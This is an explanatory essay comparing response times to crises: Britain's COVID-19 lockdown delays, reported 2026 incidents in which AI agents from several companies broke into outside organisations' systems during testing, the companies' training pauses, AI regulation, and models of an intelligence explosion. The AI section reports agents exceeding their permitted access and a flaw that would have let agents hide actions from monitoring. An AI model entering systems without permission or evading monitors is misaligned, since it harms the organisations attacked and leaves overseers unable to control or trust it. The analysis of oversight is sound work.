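Taiwan started responding earlier than the table suggests. On 31 December its health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers, and on 6 February it barred residents of mainland China. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea ordered a national lockdown in 2020. Italy ordered its whole population to stay at home on 9 March, and the UK did so on 23 March, 83 days after the first alert. By 1 July Taiwan had reported seven deaths, South Korea fewer than 300 and the UK more than 40,000.

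### What a two-week lag hides

A newly infected person usually takes several days to develop symptoms, and then needs time to get a test and a result. The official count therefore lags behind actual infections. If infections double every *D* days and the count lags by *L* days, the true number is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the reported one.

With a doubling time of three days and a lag of fourteen, infections double 4.67 times before they show up in the reports, so the true number is about 25 times the reported one. With a doubling time of seven days, the same lag hides only two doublings, a factor of four. The formula also gives the growth in infections while a government waits to act:

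| Doubling time | 7 days' delay | 14 days' delay | 21 days' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times | 128 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 18 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |

By 9 March the UK had reported 319 cases and five deaths, according to the New Statesman. If infections doubled every three days and took two weeks to be reported, about 8,100 people would already have caught the virus. The true number was probably higher, because this estimate assumes that tests would eventually find every infected person, and British testing missed most of them.

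At about this time, officials drafted a paper for COBR, the government's emergency committee. The paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published, recommended that people with symptoms stay at home immediately and that protection for the over-70s and other vulnerable groups follow in one to three weeks. Over a three-week wait, infections would grow 18-fold if they doubled every five days and 128-fold if they doubled every three days.

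Scientists disagreed about how fast the epidemic was doubling. *UK predictions for SAGE*, a paper for the government's scientific advisory group, put the doubling time at under three days and noted that even Italy's restrictions had so far only slowed doubling to between 5.5 and 6 days. Imperial College's influential Report 9 had assumed about the same doubling time as Italy's under restrictions, but for an epidemic with no restrictions. By 25 March the UK government's *Planning assumptions for the UK RWC scenario* (2020) used 3.3 days.

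Fast growth also limits how much time extra hospital capacity can add. If the number of patients doubles every three days, a health service that doubles its intensive-care beds delays running out of them by three days.

### Where Britain lost the days

The British response time can be split into detection, decision and implementation. Some scientists recognised the danger in January. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse consulted two colleagues, then warned Scotland's chief medical officer of an unprecedented emergency. In an account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he recalls a polite reply that everything was under control. Graham Medley, a member of the government's scientific advisory group SAGE, told the inquiry it was clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed, according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*.

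Heather Hallett, the inquiry's chair, published her findings on these decisions in November 2025 and summarised the response as "too little, too late". She calls February 2020 "a lost month" in her statement on the *Module 2 Report*. All four governments of the UK knew that, in the reasonable worst case, the virus could infect up to 80 per cent of the population. Yet the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no COBR meetings that month, and government work slowed during the school half-term break, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

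Officials also had poor information about the epidemic at home, because the UK had few tests and weak surveillance. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds that by 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. That was 42 days after the first confirmed British case. A minister could have taken the January warnings seriously and still believed in early March that the government had weeks left to respond.

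The decision took another ten days, partly because of the existing plan. Officials had written it for influenza, and it aimed to soften the effects of an unavoidable epidemic, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. Advisers also worried that people would tire of restrictions that began too early. The *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) record unanimous agreement on 13 March that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. A paper dated 9 March by Steven Riley, a modeller at Imperial College, had urged the government to abandon its strategy and impose intense controls such as a lockdown, according to Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020).

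News from Italy helped to change minds. One participant in the SAGE meeting of 10 March recalled passing on reports that Italian doctors were choosing which patients would get a ventilator (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and asked whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. A week later it made staying at home compulsory.

Implementation was quick by comparison. Ministers used existing public health law, and the regulations took effect on 26 March. Hallett says this allowed rapid action but led to confusing rules and less scrutiny by Parliament. The course of the disease added a further delay. On 20 March the government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, warned in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect intensive-care admissions, and that London would very likely run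 out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if ministers acted that day. Hospitals avoided the worst of the shortage by opening emergency beds and postponing other treatment.

Most of the lost time therefore came before 13 March. A day lost in February delayed the lockdown as much as a day lost in March. Less disruptive measures were also still possible in February, because health workers can trace the contacts of a few dozen patients but not of thousands. Hallett thinks that if the measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. The inquiry concludes in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) that a compulsory lockdown had become unavoidable by the time officials first considered one. It was then too late to rely on milder measures, though a lockdown could still save many lives.

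Better detection alone would not have been enough. By autumn 2020 Britain had far more tests and a good understanding of the virus, but the inquiry finds that governments again acted too late. Wales, for example, received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 18 days later.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The inquiry's best-known figure is that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 (48 per cent) fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Their model divides England's population by age and region and tracks infections, recoveries and deaths, with separate parts for hospitals and care homes. They fitted it to records of deaths, tests and hospital admissions, and to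 surveys of antibodies in blood donors, then reran it with the lockdown starting a week earlier.

With the actual timing, the model gives 48,600 deaths. Starting a week earlier reduces this to 25,600, with a 95 per cent range of 15,900 to 38,400, or 10,200 to 32,700 fewer deaths than the central estimate of 48,600. Starting a week later increases the total to 132,800. The later start would have added over three times as many deaths as the earlier start would have prevented, because the epidemic would have kept growing from a higher level.

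*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, which uses a separate, simpler model, estimates that locking down a week earlier could have prevented 34,000 deaths by 1 June and cut the lockdown from 69 days to 35.

The inquiry's executive summary said that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that this overstated the certainty. It also learned from Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller who had given evidence, that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure therefore estimates the combined effect of starting social distancing on 9 March and locking down on 16 March, not the effect of the compulsory lockdown alone.

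The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He said the published study had not made clear that it moved both sets of measures. He kept the main conclusion, which he said rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, argue that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how people would have behaved (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). They have a point, since people might have been less willing to stay at home a week earlier, when far fewer had died. But they also claim that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, which is hard to reconcile with Knock and colleagues' 2021 paper in *Science Translational Medicine*.

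The count also stops on 1 July, and Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that any lives saved must be weighed against the inflation and deprivation that followed the economic disruption, since poverty also shortens lives. That objection applies more to whether to lock down than to when, and it is somewhat weaker if an earlier lockdown would have been shorter. There is strong evidence that an earlier start would have saved many lives in the first wave, but the figure of 23,000 could easily be wrong by 10,000 in either direction.

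### What SARS and MERS had changed

Taiwan and South Korea had each handled a frightening outbreak within the previous two decades. SARS, a related coronavirus disease, reached Taiwan in 2003, and the authorities sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside. Taiwan then set up a national command centre for epidemics, stockpiled masks and strengthened its quarantine laws. It activated the command structure on 20 January 2020, the day before its first confirmed case. A week later it linked travel records to its health insurance system so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been in an affected area.

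South Korea had an earlier warning in 2015, when a traveller brought MERS, another coronavirus disease, back from the Middle East. It infected 186 people, many of them in crowded hospitals, and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals. Afterwards, new laws let health officials trace contacts through phone locations and card payments, and regulators gained the power to approve a test quickly in an emergency.

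On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop a test. Regulators approved the first one eight days later. Tests were already available when a large outbreak appeared in the city of Daegu in mid-February. Having the legal powers in advance shortened the response, as it did in the American bank rescue of 2023. Britain stopped testing most people with mild symptoms on 12 March because it lacked the capacity.

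Repeating the response to SARS would not have been enough against COVID-19, because people who felt well could also spread it. People with SARS rarely infected others before they had symptoms, so isolating the sick ended each chain of infection (scientist's account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). For COVID-19, Taiwan and South Korea had to find and quarantine contacts who were not ill, which required tests and travel data.

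Preparation explains only part of the difference in deaths. Taiwan could protect itself by closing its routes from China. Genetic studies later traced most of Britain's early infections to Spain, France and Italy, so a British ban on flights from China alone would have achieved little. Many people in East Asia were also used to wearing masks before the pandemic.

Britain's recent experience was with swine flu in 2009, which turned out to be mild. Hallett's first report, quoted by the BBC, said this had "lulled" the country into a false sense of security. A recent outbreak seems to have helped governments when it exposed a weakness in their own systems.

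### Why food, payments and public order held

In mid-March 2020, British shoppers emptied supermarket shelves of toilet paper, pasta and flour. Farms, factories and lorries were still working, but people were buying more on each trip and eating at home instead of in canteens and restaurants. Supermarkets limited purchases, and the government relaxed competition rules so that they could share stock data and delivery vehicles. Most shelves filled again within weeks. Card payments kept working, banks stayed open, and police in England and Wales recorded about a quarter less crime in the first weeks of lockdown.

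COVID-19 did not cause collapse partly because the virus put only a small share of workers out of action at once. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of people who had caught it by early December 2020 ranged from 7.6 per cent in the South West of England to 22.3 per cent in London. About 1 per cent of those infected in the first wave died, and most of the dead were old enough to have retired. The disease also did not damage power stations, roads or computer networks.

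Policy also helped. Lockdown rules let essential workers keep working, and the British government paid up to 80 per cent of the wages of employees who couldn't. Many workers elsewhere lost their jobs and waited weeks for benefits, but most rich countries replaced much of the lost income. People mostly complied with the first lockdown, and the state kept paying its police and soldiers.

These systems might have failed in a worse epidemic. If most of the population had caught the virus within a few weeks, as in the official worst case, far more drivers, nurses and engineers would have been ill at once. If the virus had been deadlier, healthy workers might have stayed home out of fear. Restrictions therefore probably protected the food supply as well as the hospitals, at least where governments could support people who lost their income. On 24 March India gave people about four hours' notice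 of a national lockdown. Millions of migrant workers lost their wages, and with trains and buses suspended, many set out to walk hundreds of kilometres home.

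## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response to them

In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. None of these incidents endangered a government or an economy, but their dates show how long AI companies and public authorities take to notice such a problem and act on it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took nine days to trace one attack to its own agents and up to eight weeks to find another. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic then paused some of their training for days or weeks. Most of the laws that might have applied had taken years to make, and some were not yet in force.

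### Nine days and twelve weeks

In the best-known attack, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it that same day, but according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had done it.

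OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July and promised a technical report. The 37-page report came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July.

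Stopping the attack took two days from detection. Finding out who was behind it took nine days from the start of the attack, and a full public account took 46. Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing whose agents were attacking it, but OpenAI was in a much better position to find out whether the agents had attacked anyone else.

The response to another OpenAI incident was far slower. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier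 test and training runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The next nine days are unusually well documented because a minister later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began checking the claim on Monday, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard about it on 19 September, the institute after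 a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told it.

In Australian time, 88 days passed between the break-in and the shutdown of the site. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it, and Services Australia took the last five. The agency would have saved a day and a half by opening the email at once. The slow response probably did little harm, since the data were not sensitive and there was no sign that the agent had kept its access, but an intruder that did keep its access would have had almost three months to use it.

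Google took even longer to disclose an incident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, during a test of its cybersecurity abilities, and that Google disclosed this on 18 September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

| Incident | Start | Disclosure by the AI company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
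| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July, to the public | 10 |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare site | 19 June (Australian time) | 10 September, to the government | 83 |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September, to the public | 110 to 140 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Google may have told the three companies before it told the public. The table also includes only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI was still finding new ones in its review in the autumn, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs and disclosed them on 30 July.

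Sometimes nobody can tell whose agent was behind an incident. Transluce, a research lab, described attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to the company.

OpenAI now aims to respond within an hour to concerns about what its agents do. Automated monitors inspect the agents' activity, and the company wants an alert to go out within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used for the monitored work.

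The target covers only activity that the monitors flag. In October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

### Pauses and a shelved release

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for getting good results, but it can teach the model to use methods its developers did not want, because the reward may depend only on the answer. OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

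Sixteen days after that announcement, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had disclosed a pause of its own. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company halted some reinforcement learning after Claude took unauthorised actions on the internet, although it had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

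OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It cut off the models' internet access and had teams of agents look for weaknesses in its defences. The agents found several, which OpenAI repaired. Training resumed after 11 days, on 1 October, and the company told the public on 23 October.

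On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but it did not stay within its instructions reliably enough. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Fifty days later OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came just days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

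Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. It had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to allow at least six more weeks of safety and security work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had caused the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also suspended the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety projects. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

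Companies can act this quickly because an executive can stop a training run without asking a legislature. The same authority lets the executive restart the run once the company is satisfied with its own repairs, so OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree that 11 days was enough.

Holding back a release would not have prevented the incidents at Hugging Face, Medicare or the three companies that Gemini hacked, because the models involved were all running inside their developers' own tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk. The article summarises interviews by the news site Axios with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at the two companies. Employees said that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market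 and harder to control. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models in-house or to stop training more advanced ones, but neither had announced a general halt.

### Forty months to a law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT was released about halfway through that period. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them.

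Even then, most of the law did not apply at once. Companies were supposed to meet its requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026. Weeks before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of these requirements to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. If there are no further delays, the requirements due in December 2027 will take effect 80 months after the Commission proposed them.

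AI can change a great deal in that time. METR measures progress by the length of task that AI can complete about half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Recent estimates suggest that this length doubles roughly every four months. If *L* is the length at the start, then after *t* months it is

*L* × 2^(*t*/4).

If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it grows 1,024-fold in 40 months. Systems that could handle one-minute tasks when the Commission made its proposal would then handle 17-hour tasks by the time the law entered into force. The 16-month postponement of the high-risk requirements adds four more doublings, or another factor of 16.

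This comparison applies today's pace to the past. Between 2019 and 2025 the doubling time was closer to seven months, which gives a 50-fold increase over 40 months. Task length is also only one measure of what a law has to deal with. A ban on discrimination in hiring still applies when software can work for longer without help, but a rule written for systems that answer one question at a time might go out of date once agents can act on the internet for hours.

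Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, pair it with the older Collingridge dilemma. The risks of a technology are hard to foresee until many people use it, and by then it is hard to regulate. The EU tried to avoid both problems by writing rules about the uses and effects of AI, whatever the underlying technology. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists in 2024, who broadly agreed that a law's durability would depend more on enforcement than on its wording or scope. Very few of the 29 worked in industry, so the survey barely reflects the views of companies that have to follow the law.

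American states have been somewhat faster. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. It will require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened. Under a similar Australian rule covering the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in.

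Illinois has passed narrower laws. In August 2024 it amended its civil rights law to stop employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, effective January 2026. In August 2025 it prohibited AI systems from providing therapy, and that law took effect immediately. A legislature can evidently move quickly when it wants to forbid one specific practice. Neither law covers agents that break into other people's computers.

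The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, so its speed is a poor guide to how fast the federal government could pass a binding law.

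The financial authorities acted within a weekend in March 2023 because earlier laws had given them powers and money. In July 2026, no comparable body had the authority to halt an AI company's training, or even to demand a list of the systems its agents had entered. Australia set up a taskforce after the Medicare break-in, partly to assess whether existing laws were adequate, and its government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

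### Proposals to slow development

If institutions can't respond faster, another way to protect society is to slow the technology. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. None of the leading companies did so. The idea returned in 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei argued for a slowdown on behalf of his own company.

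In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because companies now use it to develop more AI, and that this could leave people unable to understand or control what they are building. His other reason for slowing down is the attack on Hugging Face, which he treats as evidence that agents can already depart seriously from their developers' intentions.

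The essay proposes three steps, which Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* sets out:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they can, although compliance would be hard to verify.

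Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Such evaluators would mainly shorten the response time, since they could report an incident before the company decided its investigation was finished. Limits on development would lengthen the response window.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November and turned the idea into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold if the company had not improved its safety and security to match.

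Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds and improves its successors without human involvement. He says current models can't yet do this but may be able to soon. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

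Suppose a company produces a new model every 120 days and each model starts work on its successor immediately. Making each model wait 14 days before starting would lengthen the cycle to at most 134 days, an increase of 12 per cent. A wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by 50 to 75 per cent. The real increases would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

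### Who objects, and why

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The worry is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei shares part of this concern and rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But he thinks the democracies have room to go more slowly. Alberto agrees, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI are too far ahead for China to catch up soon.

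That argument depends on the size of the lead, which could shrink during a long slowdown. China has not welcomed the proposal either. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. As long as both governments think this way, Amodei's third step has little chance.

Competitors have mostly praised the idea, but their support has limits. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed it and then said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect the public from misuse of a released product, but it would do little about agents that escape from a test. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta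 was moving in the opposite direction. A company that waits 90 days while its rivals don't wait could lose customers and investors. UNN attributes Anthropic's choice of 14 days to this pressure.

Others distrust the call to slow down because it came from the head of an AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics go further and call his essay a marketing exercise. The later delay is evidence against this, since Anthropic says the setbacks have been costly and announced them eleven days after its shares began trading.

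Karpf's question is still a good one even if Amodei is sincere. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which dates they could examine, and the Medicare break-in on 18 June fell outside them. Evaluators with permanent access would be harder to restrict in this way, but for now each company decides which evaluators to admit and on what terms.

Others think pacing is too weak and want to stop the development of advanced AI entirely, because they do not believe that anyone can make it safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he has not said what evidence would persuade him. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came somewhat closer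 to the critics' position on 22 November, when he called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

A law could address Karpf's concern and protect a cautious company from its less cautious rivals, because every company would have to wait equally long. But Congress would have to pass it, and Trump, who has already refused to slow down, could veto it.

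## An intelligence explosion within months or years

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. AI companies now use their models for much of their own research, and economists have begun to estimate how strong this feedback is. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that the feedback was still too weak to sustain accelerating progress by itself, but was getting stronger. If it becomes strong enough, years of AI progress could happen in months, and governments would have to rely mostly on the laws and plans they already had.

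### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by their length in *Superintelligence* (2014), because the length limits what people could do about them:

| Takeoff | Length | What people would have time for |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Negotiating treaties, training experts, building new institutions and correcting mistakes |
| Moderate | Months or years | Using existing institutions and security measures, but hardly building new ones |
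| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing, so the outcome depends on earlier preparations |

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely. A moderate one would put officials in roughly the position of the American bank regulators in March 2023.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of 19 per cent a year, faster than any on record. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent growth a year, and took roughly 15 years to double during the boom after the Second World War.

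Christiano expects a slow takeoff in this sense. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that already has large effects on the economy. If he is right, governments would get an unmistakable warning. But economic output depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do. A company that kept its best systems for its own research could make great progress before economic growth sped up.

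In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a company automates its programming in early 2027 and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year, before most of the economy has changed. This takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's.

### Why each doubling could come sooner

In the simplest model of the feedback, the outcome depends only on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much AI work a company gets out of the same chips. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce.

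If *r* is 2, each new doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much work as the last one. The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the work takes 1.41/2, or about 0.71, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives:

| *r* | Length of the next three doublings, in months | What happens in the long run |
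|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24, 48, 96 | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | Progress continues at a steady rate |
| 1.2 | 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | Progress speeds up without limit by month 110 |
| 2 | 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | Progress speeds up without limit by month 41 |

The total time in the last two rows has a limit because each doubling is shorter than the one before by a constant fraction, so even an endless series of doublings would take a finite time. For *r* = 2, the total is 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months, roughly as long as the European Union took to pass the AI Act.

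Most of the change comes at the end. With *r* = 2, the first eight doublings take just over 38 months and make the software 256 times as efficient. The next eight take about ten weeks and multiply efficiency by 256 again. If companies reported to a regulator every six months, the first report would show a 37 per cent rise in efficiency, while a report covering months 32 to 38 would show a ninefold rise.

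*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of *r* that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from past progress in three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Using averages across the three areas and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. About 17 months after AI had taken over all the research, it would be improving ten times as fast as today.

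The estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computing power, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from the extra chips. That would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training, which would make them too low.

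The averages also imply, oddly, that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it would at most double the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work, as Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If it exactly doubled the pace and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The assumption about doubling researchers therefore matters much less than whether *r* is above 1.

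### What could slow the feedback down

No real technology can improve without limit in 41 months, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it could. The formula has to fail at some point, but people disagree about how soon. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that such growth normally flattens into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches its mathematical limit. Nobody knows where the flattening would begin for AI research.

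Ord shows that if the time from one generation of AI to the next cannot fall below some minimum, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. A large training run can currently take three months or more. At three months per generation, a company would produce ten generations in 30 months. Each might be far better than the last, but people would have three months to examine it before the next arrived. The waiting periods that Amodei proposed in November would lengthen this interval, but companies may find ways to shorten it, for example by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one.

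The simple model also assumes that the AI workforce grows without becoming more intelligent. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems do. Millions of average researchers might still miss a discovery that needs an exceptional one. But companies could also use the gains to train more intelligent systems, so Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound.

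These automated researchers would need computers for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If the workforce grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing time. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Researchers can already learn something about large models from small tests, but it is unclear whether these will remain good enough.

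Data could run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support today's rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can produce its own attempts and check them within seconds, so it needs less human text. Checking whether a drug works takes much longer, because biologists have to wait for results from cells and later from patients.

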